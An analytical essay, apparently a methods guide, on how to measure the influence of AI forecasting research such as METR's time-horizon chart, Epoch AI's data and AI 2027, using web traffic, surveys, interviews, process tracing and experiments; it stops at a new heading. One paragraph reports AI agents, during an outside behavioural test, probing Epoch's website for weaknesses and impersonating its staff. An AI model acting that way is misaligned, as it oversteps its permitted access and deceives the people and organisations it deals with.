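In one case people can partly calculate what a forecast would be without METR. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that the AI Futures Project now combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. One uses time horizons, and another uses "coding uplift", how much AI speeds up programmers. Visitors to the project's website can switch between the methods and compare the dates, which would show how much the time-horizon data affects the model's output. The comparison wouldn't show what the forecasters would have believed if METR had never existed, because they chose the weights and other inputs after years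 of looking at METR's work.

### Readers who choose sources that agree with them

Suppose 100 officials have an opinion about AI before they look for research, and half expect rapid progress. Of those 50, 30 choose to read METR. Of the 50 who expect slow progress, 10 do. So 75% of METR's 40 readers expect rapid progress, compared with 33% of the 60 officials who don't read it. The gap is 42 points even though reading METR hasn't changed anyone's mind.

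Policymakers do seem to choose research this way. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* describes a study that combined a content analysis with interviews of policymakers. In 73% of the instances of conceptual use it found, someone was trying to persuade other policymakers. Virtually all the policymakers interviewed said the persuasiveness of the evidence guided which research they used. This makes conceptual use hard to separate from symbolic use. An official may cite METR's chart in a briefing to win an argument at a meeting, and a colleague there may learn something from the chart without citing it in their own briefing.

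### How a report can matter without being news

A report can help its readers coordinate even if they already knew its content. Suppose Ines wants to reserve land for a substation, which is worth doing only if the grid operator builds a line to it. She and the operator's planner both privately expect demand from data centres to double, but neither knows what the other expects. Then a widely read report predicts that demand will double, and both attend its launch. Each now knows that the other has seen the prediction, knows that the other knows this, and so on, which makes the prediction common knowledge in the strict sense. They have learned nothing about demand, but each has learned something about what the other will probably do.

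A researcher could detect this effect by asking people for their private estimates as well as the figures in their plans. If the report serves as a shared reference, the planned figures should move towards the report's number while the private estimates stay the same. When the publisher revises the number, plans in several offices should change together, including in offices with better data.

A report can also save time. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Epoch AI that he had a chatbot turn Epoch's statistics into flashcards to have the right numbers on hand for quick estimates. He could presumably have found many of them elsewhere, more slowly. Evaluators could estimate the time saved by checking how long a team took to find such figures before Epoch published them, or how long a similar team takes without Epoch's statistics. Sometimes people would have gone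 without the figures. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report that compared Germany's computing capacity with the rest of the world's. If his team would otherwise have dropped the comparison, the database changed the report's content.

Finally, a report can make a belief respectable. An official may have expected very rapid AI progress for years but kept it out of briefings for lack of a source that colleagues would accept. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that people in Washington's federal policy circles trust Epoch because they don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Her account was hand-picked, like Rohin Shah's, but it describes how the effect might work. A survey could test for the effect by asking officials for their views anonymously and comparing the answers with the statements they sign.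 If a report made the belief respectable, the signed statements should change after publication while the anonymous answers hardly move. The effect can be valuable or harmful, depending on whether the belief is true.

### Testing whether the reader already knew

The simplest test is when the reader first held the belief. AISI had its 4.7-month estimate in February, so nothing published in March can have produced it. Dates can rule out a report as the cause but can't prove that it was, because a belief that appears after the report also appears after the model's release. Comparing many releases would help separate the two. If METR's results came out one week after some releases and six weeks after others, a researcher could check whether readers' statements follow the release or the report.

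It also matters how specific the belief is. A minister who says that AI's abilities double "every four months" could have got this from Anthropic, AISI or a newspaper. Copied errors and data versions could narrow down the source, but a better sign of learning is a reader adopting a claim that contradicts their other sources. If a ministry's usual consultants predict slow growth and it switches to Epoch AI's higher estimate, it is less likely to have got that estimate from common knowledge.

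Another approach is to compare readers with people who were equally well informed but didn't see the report. Suppose 70% of officials who have seen METR's chart expect rapid progress, against 30% of those who haven't. Some of that gap exists because people who see the chart also use AI tools and follow AI news. If 62% of officials who do both but haven't seen the chart expect rapid progress, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 8. Such officials may be hard to find, since anyone who follows AI news closely has probably come across METR. Controlled experiments and some natural experiments can provide a better comparison group.

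Recording readers' beliefs before publication protects against faulty memory and selection. The AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts with reasons, so outsiders can check why they changed. Between April and May 2025, Lifland's median date from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute the change to feedback on the model, but without the record, someone might have credited a new measurement.

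Even when readers' forecasts are recorded, a change in them could come from the report or from a model release that came out in between. To help separate the two, researchers should ask readers shortly before publication what they expect the report to find. Suppose Ines expects METR to report a time horizon of 6 hours for the next model, Karl expects 12 and Dana expects 15, and METR then publishes 16. Ines has the most to learn from the number and Dana has almost nothing. If Dana's forecasts change as much as Ines's, either something else changed Dana's forecasts, or Dana cares less about the number than about everybody else now being able to see it.

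## Web traffic and referral data

Most people who open one of Epoch AI's charts never cite it, so a citation search can't find them, but Epoch's website records their visits. These records are good evidence of exposure but of little else. They also miss many of the readers funders care most about, because officials and investors often share research privately.

### What a website records

When Ines, the energy official, opens a page on Epoch AI's site, Epoch's server logs the time, the page, the type of browser and her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. Anyone can look up who runs the network behind an IP address and roughly where it is, so Epoch may be able to tell that the visit came from her ministry. Her browser usually also sends the referrer, the site whose link she followed. Browsers now normally send only the site's name, so Epoch may learn she came from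 a newspaper but not which article she was reading.

Many organisations also use an analytics service such as Google Analytics, which runs a script in the visitor's browser to record which pages they open, how long they stay and which files they download. Its figures rarely match the server log, because visitors who block scripts and most simple automated programs appear only in the log.

Analytics services try to give each visit a source, such as a search engine, Facebook or a newsletter with tagged links, to use examples from Google's *About traffic-source dimensions*. A tag is extra text at the end of a web address that identifies where the link appeared. The source "direct" covers any visit without a clear referral source, according to Google's *[GA4] Understand (direct) / (none) traffic*, although *About traffic-source dimensions* describes it as a typed address or a bookmark. Litwa,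 who audits websites' analytics, found that typed addresses were a small minority of the direct visits he saw. The rest included clicks in untagged emails, PDFs and apps. Chat and messaging apps usually don't send a referrer either, according to the web analytics blog Analytics Mania.

Suppose Ines, who works at a ministry, finds an Epoch AI report through a tagged newsletter link, then emails 15 colleagues the address without the tag. Ten open it, so Epoch records one visit from the newsletter and ten direct visits. One colleague saves the PDF to a shared drive, where 30 people read it without visiting the site. Another pastes a chart into a slide for the minister. The ministry may send all its office traffic through one IP address, while a colleague at home looks like any other broadband customer. A colleague using a VPN, which reroutes an internet connection, may appear to be in another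 country.

Visit counts can be too high because email security software often opens links to check them for malware, which can record a visit before anybody has read the message. Google Analytics can also credit a repeat visit to an earlier source. It assigns each session, or continuous visit, to a single source, and a later direct visit doesn't replace an earlier referrer. If a reader first arrives from a newsletter and returns a week later from a bookmark, Google Analytics can credit the newsletter with both visits.

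### Published reach figures

Epoch AI published figures for its 2025 reach and compared each with 2024. The AI Futures Project has given less detail about AI 2027. A few weeks after the release, it reported on its blog that almost a million people had visited the web page and 166,000 had watched an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The AI Futures Project (2025) then cited about a million unique visitors and 5,000 blog subscribers when it asked for donations on the funding site Manifund.

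| Published figure | Growth since 2024 | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 987,000 active website users | 4.3 times | Roughly, a browser or device that someone used for more than a glance |
| Epoch AI: 6,700 linking domains | 4 times | A website with at least one link to Epoch, whether a ministry or a spam blog |
| Epoch AI: 107 notable mentions | 2 times | An article or report that Epoch considered notable |
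| Epoch AI: 10,300 newsletter subscribers | 2.8 times | An email address, whether or not its owner reads the newsletter |
| Epoch AI: 31,000 Twitter followers | 2 times | An account |
| AI 2027: about 1 million unique visitors | None (new in 2025) | Probably a browser or device that opened the page |

Epoch AI doesn't name the tool behind its first figure, but "active users" is a standard measure in Google Analytics. According to Google's *[GA4] Understand user metrics*, an active user is someone who engaged with the site, for example in a session that lasted at least ten seconds or included two page views. A visitor could see within ten seconds that the line on METR's chart goes up, but probably wouldn't learn that the chart's hours measure human working time.

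These counts may record one person as three users if she opens the site on her work laptop, phone and home computer, while 30 people who read the PDF on a shared drive aren't counted at all. "Almost a million people" is therefore less precise than it sounds.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports reading time as well as views. Data Insights are short articles built around one chart, and Gradient Updates are newsletter commentaries. Together they had nearly 500,000 views on Epoch's website and nearly 5,000 hours of engagement, or about 36 seconds a view. Many short views and a few long ones could produce the same average. For example, 450,000 views of ten seconds and 50,000 of four and a half minutes would also total 5,000 hours. Epoch could clarify this by publishing how many views lasted more than, say, two minutes.

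Related posts on Twitter had over 6 million impressions, which count each time a post appears on a screen. Epoch ranked its articles by website views but noted that impressions might have been a better measure, since it gets more engagement on social media. Impressions seem better for measuring exposure, because a reader can take in a chart without leaving Twitter. Adding impressions to website views would count twice anyone who saw a post and then clicked through to the article.

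The AI Futures Project could also estimate how many visitors read most of AI 2027. The scenario branches near the end, where readers choose between a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The number of visitors who opened at least one ending would be a fair estimate of how many read that far, though some probably skipped ahead. The project gave the total number of visitors but not the number who opened an ending.

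Outside companies also estimate traffic, which helps when an organisation publishes no figures. Similarweb (2025) estimated that METR's site had 188,200 visits in October 2025 and that LessWrong, a discussion forum with many posts about AI risk, had 1.8 million. Similarweb doesn't use the sites' own logs, so its figures are better for rough comparisons than for exact counts. They also leave out the many people who see METR's chart only in newspapers, on social media or in Epoch AI's copy.

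### Growth in visits without growth in influence

Epoch AI's active users rose from about 230,000 in 2024 to 987,000 in 2025. Interest in AI grew over the same period, so some of the new visitors came because they had started to care about AI, and would have gone to another site if Epoch's hadn't existed. A simple correction is

relative growth = growth in visitors / growth in interest in the subject

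If interest in AI data doubled in 2025, Epoch's 4.3-fold audience growth was 2.15 times the growth in interest. If interest also rose 4.3-fold, Epoch kept its share, and if interest rose sixfold, Epoch lost share. Google publishes the relative popularity of search terms, so an analyst could use searches for "AI benchmarks" or "AI data centres" to estimate how much interest grew. But people increasingly ask chatbots instead of searching, so search data would understate that growth and make Epoch's relative growth look too high.

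Epoch AI also released 2.7 times as many Data Insights and ten times as many newsletter issues as in 2024, though 30% fewer reports and papers. Publishing more pages can increase search traffic even if each page has no more effect on its readers than before.

Epoch's most visited page in 2025 was the front page of its Benchmarking Hub, which collects models' test scores from developers, other organisations and Epoch's own tests. In a total for the whole site, someone who opens that page to see which chatbot is best at mathematics counts the same as an official who uses Epoch's compute data to plan a power grid. Visitor numbers for each page would at least separate these two groups. Daily figures would also help, because a jump on a release date is easier to interpret than a yearly total.

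### When an AI assistant reads the page

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot how fast training compute is growing, and the answer includes Epoch AI's estimate. She has learned from Epoch's work, but whether Epoch can tell depends on how the chatbot got the number.

| How Ines gets the number | Epoch AI's server log | Epoch AI's analytics |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers from its training data | Nothing that day, though a crawler may have copied the page months earlier | Nothing |
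| The chatbot fetches the page while she waits | A request from the AI company's network | Usually nothing |
| She clicks a link in the answer, in a web browser | Her visit, usually with the chatbot's site as referrer | A visit from the chatbot's site |
| She clicks a link in the chatbot's phone app | Her visit, perhaps with no referrer | Often a direct visit |
| An AI agent opens the page in a browser for her | A visit that may look like a person's | Possibly an active user |

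(A crawler is a program that copies web pages in bulk.)

The third row is the only one in which Epoch can easily see that a person arrived through an assistant. Downloads have the same problem. Adam Kaufman's flashcards, which a chatbot made from Epoch's data files, would appear in the log as at most a few downloads, however often he uses them.

Visits can therefore stay flat while use grows quickly. If *N* people want a figure, a share *s* of them ask an assistant, and a share *c* of those click through to the source, then

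visits = N × (1 − s + s × c)

Suppose 1,000 people want a figure from Epoch AI one year. If 10% of them ask an AI assistant, 10% of those click through to Epoch's site, and everyone else goes there directly, Epoch gets 910 visits. The next year 2,000 people want the figure, but 60% ask an assistant. If the click-through rate stays the same, Epoch gets 920 visits, about 1% more, even though its audience has doubled.

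These shares are invented. Epoch's impact report doesn't give real ones or a separate figure for visits from assistants. Sensor Tower, which sells data on digital markets, found that ChatGPT gained more visitors and visits in the United States in 2025 than Google did, although Google still had over four times as much traffic. Both totals cover every kind of use, so they show only that people are using ChatGPT more. Producers need the click-through rate for their own subject, which AI companies are better placed to measure.

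### Programs that look like visitors

Analytics services filter out the automated programs they recognise, but AI agents that use ordinary browsers are harder to detect. If automated visits made up 5% of Epoch AI's active users in 2024 and 20% in 2025, the number of human users would have grown by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 4.3. Epoch's impact report doesn't give the amount of automated traffic included in its figure.

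Agents can impersonate people as well as inflate the count. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three incidents in October 2026 that involved the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside test of how AI systems behave, agents probed Epoch's site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they didn't access any private data. Three incidents hardly affect a year's traffic, but an agent that can impersonate staff could also fill in a download form and claim to work for a government, so a producer can't assume that every answer comes from a person.

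Server logs can separate some automated visits from human ones. Many crawlers include their name in each request, and visits from cloud networks that open hundreds of pages a minute are unlikely to come from people. Some AI companies use one name for programs that collect training data and another for programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Counting the second kind is more useful, since each fetch suggests that somebody wanted the information. However, one question can trigger several fetches, and an assistant can reuse a stored copy to answer many people.

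### What a careful producer could do

Tagged links are the easiest improvement to make. In 2025 Epoch AI briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, spoke to congressional staff and British AI officials, and took part in EPRI's annual conference for electricity companies. It could give each audience a different link to the same report. If 12 of 40 congressional staffers opened theirs and three came back a month later to download the data, Epoch would learn something about a small but important audience that it can't learn from a total of 987,000. Tagged links inside PDFs would also identify readers who received the file from a colleague. However, the tag stays on a forwarded link, so a journalist who gets it from a staffer will be counted as a staffer.

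Downloads deserve more weight than page views because few people download a spreadsheet by accident. A producer could look up who owns the network behind each download's IP address and sort the downloads into governments, universities, investment firms, AI developers and unknown. The unknown group will probably be the largest, since people at home and in small organisations use ordinary internet providers. The producer should report it as unknown, because spreading it across the other groups would assume that officials are as easy to identify as other users.

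A short question at the point of download could reach some of these people. "What would you have used if this weren't available?" is better than "What will you use this for?" because it asks directly about the counterfactual. People who feel forced to answer tend to type nonsense, so the producer should ask only a random tenth of downloaders and let them skip the question. Those who answer will still be unusually keen readers, but a broader group than the people whose testimonials a producer chooses to print.

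Privacy protections limit web traffic data. EU law can treat an IP address as personal data, and European sites generally need visitors' consent before they use analytics cookies, small files used to recognise a returning browser. Visitors who refuse may be missing from the statistics, so a site can undercount its European readers relative to its American ones. Google also withholds some data when numbers are small, to make it harder to identify individuals.

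A producer could go further and give every official a personal link, but then it would know who in a ministry had read about which risks and when. Officials wouldn't want such a record, nor would investment funds that profit from acting early, and some readers would stop visiting. A more reasonable policy is to sort each IP address into a category, delete the address, and never publish a category with fewer than ten readers. Under that policy, if six officials decide how much grid capacity Ines's country builds and all six have read the report, the published figures won't show it.

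## Interviews, surveys and testimony

Researchers can ask readers what they did with a report after they closed the page, which server logs don't record. Surveys, interviews and public remarks are the only evidence in which readers describe their own beliefs and decisions. Their answers depend on memory, politeness and who is asking.

### What Epoch AI's readers report

For its 2025 impact survey, Epoch AI asked people how its research had supported their work that year. It published ten of the answers with names attached.

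| Type of use | Who reported it | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Input to their own analysis | Luke Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving | Taking parameter values for an analysis of AI timelines (when AI will reach particular abilities) |
| | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Setting the rate of software progress in a forecasting model |
| | Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | Comparing unreleased models with a method DeepMind had paid for |
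| | Philip Fox, KIRA Center | Comparing Germany's computing capacity with other countries' |
| | Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | Memorising figures for quick estimates |
| Better understanding | Caleb Withers, Center for a New American Security | Describing the rise of reasoning models accurately in policy reports |
| Citing and presenting | Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI | Citing Epoch more often than most organisations |
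| | Tao Burga, Institute for Progress | Citing Epoch more than probably any other organisation |
| | Rishi Bommasani, Stanford | Using Epoch's material in talks |
| Reputation | Abigail Olvera, Golden Gate Institute for AI | Hearing people in Washington praise Epoch |

The five people who used Epoch's data or methods in their own analysis come closest to instrumental use, but none of the ten describes a decision that would have gone differently without Epoch. Muehlhauser comes nearest to describing one. He writes that Coefficient Giving's strategy for AI grants depends heavily on timelines, and that its updated timeline analysis often took its numbers from Epoch's reports. He doesn't say whether those numbers made the timelines shorter or longer, or which grants might change as a result.

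When the input is a number, the user can sometimes work out what difference it made by rerunning the calculation with the figure they would otherwise have used. Suppose Lifland's model gives a median date of 2030 with Epoch's rate of software progress and 2031 with his alternative. Epoch's figure then moved his forecast by a year. If both rates give 2030, Epoch probably only saved him some work. This is easy to check during the analysis but much harder a year later, when nobody remembers the alternative.

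Withers's answer is the clearest example of conceptual use. Anderljung and Burga say they often cite Epoch, which is weak evidence that they learned from it.

Epoch calls the people it surveyed "key stakeholders who benefit from our work", so the survey left out anyone who had tried the work and found it useless. Epoch then chose which answers to print, and it doesn't give the questions, the number of people it asked or the number who replied. If 15 people had used its figures in calculations, the published results could look the same whether Epoch had asked 20 people or 500.

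Nobody on the list works for a government or an investment fund. Most work at think tanks and nonprofits that specialise in AI, and would have followed the subject closely without Epoch. Three belong to organisations with financial ties to Epoch. Coefficient Giving was Epoch's largest donor in 2025, Google DeepMind commissioned the method that Shah uses, and the AI Index, where Bommasani's colleagues work, commissioned data from Epoch. These ties don't make their answers false. A donor that gives $8.5 million has good reason to find out whether the work is useful, but it also has a reason to believe it spent the money well.

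Epoch could learn more by surveying a random sample of its 10,300 newsletter subscribers. Suppose it wrote to 300 of them, 120 answered, and six named a decision that Epoch's work had changed. That would be 5% of those who answered and 2% of those it wrote to. The true share would probably lie between the two, since people who had made good use of the work would be more likely to reply. These percentages would look less impressive than ten enthusiastic quotations, but a funder could use them to estimate how common such use is.

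### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 the post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* started a dispute over whether there is better evidence than testimony that forecasting research has been worth funding. The dispute took place mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has paid for much of the work on forecasting.

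Its author, whom other contributors call Marcus, had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. He points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). He later admitted that he hadn't added up the grants, so the total is a rough guess.

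Marcus argues that after so much spending, supporters should be able to point to results, as animal welfare groups can point to hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved. He thinks forecasters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. If forecasts helped with decisions, he would expect most of the money to go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for prediction markets on important questions, but it has gone mostly to platforms and tools. His explanation is that forecasting became part of the movement's culture because it is fun, and because moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world's knowledge.

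The lack of visible results is a problem for forecasting's supporters, but Marcus's comparison holds forecasting to a stricter standard than some of his own examples. He counts AI legislation that has passed or nearly passed as a tangible result, yet it is about as hard to work out who caused a law as who changed an official's mind.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied at length and declared his interest. Much of his evidence is confidential. He writes that FRI has informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He also writes that FRI has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. He says officials became interested after FRI's benchmark of AI forecasting suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters within about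 a year if the trend continued.

His public evidence is mostly citations. The International AI Safety Report, Stanford's AI Index and RAND, a large American research organisation, have cited FRI. He also says FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired a grant programme for better AI benchmarks, run by what is now Coefficient Giving. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other.

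Rosenberg also says he has been disappointed by most evaluations of think tanks and similar research organisations, and wants FRI to do better. He isn't sure that forecasting research will have enough impact in future, and he finds that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate progress in AI. These admissions are more credible than his claims of influence because they weaken his case for funding FRI.

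Marcus replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He suggested that FRI estimate how much each decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the better choice:

value of the forecast = gain from the better choice × (chance of that choice with the forecast − chance without it)

Suppose a $50 million grant programme would do 10% more good with a better design, a gain worth $5 million. If a forecast raised the chance of choosing that design from 40% to 60%, the forecast was worth $1 million. But this estimate depends almost entirely on the 40% chance without the forecast, which nobody observed. Eva Vivalt of the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, proposed pooling rough estimates of this kind for projects that aren't public. She said that organisations that together spend over $100 billion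 a year are interested in forecasts, but that the vast majority of them won't do anything substantive with the forecasts.

Influence can also do harm. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. One critic, who remembered the figure as 1%, thought even that absurdly low, and argued that FRI's advice may have made companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work on those policies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. Proof of FRI's influence would not settle their disagreement about whether it was good.

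Some of the demand for forecasts may also be symbolic. A contributor to *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting*, an earlier discussion, had heard that people value superforecasters' probabilities because being "backed by science" makes them look more credible. Rosenberg writes that government reports can't easily cite ordinary forecasting platforms. FRI's studies are easier to cite, but officials who want support for a decision they have already made value that as much as officials who are still deciding.

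The two sides never agreed on what would count as success. In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, one contributor asked which measure, threshold or examples would be enough to justify the funding. The answer should depend on how much time and money the work takes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of an annual AI forecasting survey said he couldn't tell how much impact it had. But he had spent only 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, so one useful result every few years might be enough, whereas an organisation that has received tens of millions of dollars needs much more.

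### What a confidential claim is worth

Rosenberg's claims about companies and national security officials are some evidence, even though an outsider can't check them. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that FRI has changed an important decision. Suppose also that Rosenberg, its chief executive, would have a 90% chance of reporting some influence if it had, and a 60% chance if it hadn't. He could report influence in good faith in the second case because officials thanked him warmly and told him the briefing was useful. His claim then raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to 39%.

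The increase is small because people in Rosenberg's position would often make the claim whether or not it were true. It would be larger if he rarely claimed influence, and his admissions suggest that he is more careful than most.

An independent reviewer could make a much bigger difference. Suppose a reviewer who read the confidential files and interviewed the officials would confirm 80% of true claims and 10% of mistaken ones. If the reviewer confirmed FRI's claim, an outsider's belief in it should rise from 39% to 84%. Marcus offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and said he might change his mind. He would be a good choice because readers would believe a sceptic who was convinced by the evidence.

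FRI already shows its case studies to its funders and asks them to judge the impact. The funders know more than an outsider does, so their continued support is some evidence that the cases are real. But Marcus complains that these same funders are too fond of forecasting, and their approval can't show whether he is right.

FRI could also keep its clients anonymous and still publish the number of confidential cases, the type of organisation in each, whether the client changed its plan, and when FRI expects to release the details. It could ask each client to confirm in writing that a particular draft changed. An anonymous list showing that three of twelve clients changed their plans would be more informative than a general statement about important decisions, because an organisation that only wanted to impress people wouldn't report the nine clients who didn't.

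### What JD Vance took from AI 2027

Public figures sometimes mention what they have read without being surveyed about it. The best-known case for AI forecasts is a remark by US Vice President JD Vance in May 2025. In the podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him how worried he was about AI. Vance listed several worries and then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

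Vance didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly AI 2027. Douthat had just referred to a previous guest's prophecies of doom, and about a week earlier he had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Supporters now use Vance's remark as proof of the scenario's reach. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe it as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance".

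Vance probably read at least some of the scenario. He volunteered that he hadn't listened to the podcast, and someone who only wanted to please the host could have claimed to have done both. But he might have read all of it, only the opening, or a summary from his staff.

The rest of the interview contains little sign that the scenario changed his mind. AI 2027 depicts dramatic change within a few years, but Vance expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy. He compared AI with the cash machine, which he said had changed bank tellers' work without reducing their numbers, and thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher pay. He worried more about lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. His worry that AI could soon destroy cybersecurity is closer to the scenario's concerns, but many people were warning about that in 2025.

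Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. One critic of AI 2027 takes this as a sign that the scenario failed, arguing that its plot is mainly about a race with China and that this is what Vance remembered. Another reader thinks it was a great success for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable, since American policymakers had seen technology as a contest with China for over a decade. A third is impressed that Vance engaged with the scenario but sees no sign that he changed his priorities.

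The third reader has the strongest argument. Douthat brought up both the pause and the arms race, so Vance's answer isn't good evidence that he got either idea from AI 2027. His concern about China was also common in Washington before the scenario came out. To detect a change, a researcher would need to compare what Vance thought about a pause in March 2025 with what he said in May. If he had brought up a more distinctive idea himself, such as AI systems that speed up AI research, that would be better evidence that he had drawn on AI 2027 or a similar source.

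Vance's later remarks are weak evidence of whether AI 2027 influenced him, because someone who had never read it could hold the same views. In September 2026, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* reported that he had told a Christian podcaster that he felt a strange spiritual darkness around some AI companies. He was still uneasy about AI that seems like a person, much as he had been about chatbots in 2025, but he has also advocated innovation without "excessive regulation".

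### How to interview a decision-maker

A researcher interviewing Vance could ask better questions than a podcast host with half an hour left and other subjects to cover. Research interviews also work for less famous officials.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Epoch AI's forecast of power demand affected the plan at Ines's energy ministry. The researcher should first ask Ines when the ministry last changed its estimate of demand from data centres, who was in the room, and which documents people brought. If the first question is "How did Epoch's forecast influence your plan?", Ines can tell which answer the researcher hopes for and will search her memory for something that fits. If she mentions Epoch herself, that is better evidence than if she only agrees that she used it. The researcher can name Epoch at the end, in a list with other sources.

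The next step is to ask what the ministry would have done without Epoch's report. It is better to ask what the previous draft said, who else had offered a figure, and which plan the minister would have signed with only the grid operator's numbers than to ask "Would you have decided differently without Epoch?", which is too vague to answer well. If the grid operator had offered nearly the same figure, Epoch's report probably made little difference to the plan, however much Ines liked it.

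Memory errors can make a report's influence look smaller or larger than it was. People often remember their old beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. Ines's estimate for data centres, for example, rose from 30% in January to 50% in June. If in June she remembers her January estimate as 40%, the researcher will see only half the actual change. She may also credit a vivid report for a change that came mostly from months of meetings. The researcher should therefore ask for the dated January briefing with its figure and show it to her during the interview. An old email can also remind her of people and arguments she had forgotten.

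Some people claim to have read things they haven't. To measure this, a survey can include a report that doesn't exist. Suppose 40% of officials claim to have read METR's report and 10% claim to have read the invented one. If everyone who read METR's report says so, and the others claim it as often as they claim the invented report, then

true share of readers = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 33%

The correction is rough, because people are more likely to claim a famous report than an obscure one.

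Officials also use research to persuade colleagues, as in the study that the William T. Grant Foundation describes. Asking whether research changed their own minds would miss this, so an interviewer should ask Ines whom she showed the report to and then interview those people.

The producer of a report shouldn't do the interviewing, since few officials will tell a producer such as Epoch AI that they didn't finish its report. People who have left government can often speak more freely. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, for example, comes from a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury who led its team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine. The adviser now runs the Swift Centre, which does applied forecasting, and so has an interest in how people explain these failures. An interviewer should also talk to officials who saw the research and rejected it. If none of them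 can give a reason, they may not have considered it seriously.

### Tracing one decision

Process tracing is a method for finding out what caused a single event, such as a ministry's choice of plan. The researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it in drafts, emails, minutes and interviews. The method relies mainly on two kinds of test.

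Political scientists use a *hoop test* to look for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. For example, Epoch's report can't have changed Ines's plan unless somebody involved knew of its contents before the ministry settled the plan. If nobody did, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. Finding that somebody did wouldn't prove the explanation, because officials receive plenty of reports that don't affect them.

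A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the research had influenced the decision, such as an email from the minister's office that reads "Replace the consultants' figure with Epoch's and add the second substation." That email would nearly prove influence, but failing to find it would be much weaker evidence against influence, because people often make such decisions in conversation and don't write them down.

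Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Epoch's report changed the plan. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how differently the two tests work.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the report changed the plan | Chance if it didn't | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: someone knew the contents in time | 98% | 50% | 46% | 2% |
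| Smoking gun: an email orders the change | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Figures count as missing only if the researcher had proper access to the records that would contain them. A search of published documents won't turn up internal emails, so failing to find one there is no evidence that none exists. Freedom of information laws can help researchers get records from governments, but not from companies or private funders.

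The benchmarks programme that Rosenberg mentions would suit this method, because FRI can discuss it in public. He says the tournament's forecasters expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks didn't explain why people disagreed about AI's effects on the world. The funder cites the tournament in its public description of the programme, and someone told FRI that the tournament played a part in the launch.

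The public citation nearly passes a hoop test. It shows that the funder's staff knew of the tournament by the time they published the description, but they might have designed the programme first and added the citation later. Early planning notes would show whether they did.

For a smoking gun, the researcher should look in those notes for the finding about disagreement. Anyone who followed AI closely could see that models were running out of benchmarks, but few people would have had evidence on whether benchmark scores explained disputes over AI's impact. If an early memo cites that finding as a reason to pay for a different kind of benchmark, the tournament very probably influenced the design. The researcher would still have to ask the staff whether they would have launched a similar programme without the tournament, and how much later.

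One well-documented success doesn't show how often forecasts matter, especially if FRI picks the case. To estimate that, the researcher should start from decisions, for example by listing every AI grant programme that a group of funders launched over two years, drawing 20 at random, and tracing which sources affected each one. If a forecast had changed one of the 20, the estimate would be 5%, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

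## Controlled experiments

An interviewer has to ask Ines what she would have believed without a report. An experimenter can instead ask people like her who never received it. Suppose a researcher puts 400 officials' names in a hat, draws 200, and sends those 200 METR's latest report. Some officials in each group will resemble Karl, the analyst who had already reached the report's conclusion from public data. But the draw takes no account of what anyone knows, so both groups should contain about the same share of Karls. If a company releases a new model that week, both groups hear about it. The researcher can then estimate

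average learning = average belief in the group sent the report − average belief in the other group

If the averages are 48% and 44%, the report changed its readers' average by four percentage points. If 30% of readers learned nothing, the rest changed by about 5.7 points on average. The researcher can calculate the four-point effect but can't tell which readers learned something.

The method needs large groups. With ten officials in each, chance could easily put five officials like Karl in one group and one in the other. With 200 in each, the share of such officials in the two groups will rarely differ by more than nine percentage points.

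### What officials do with a study's results

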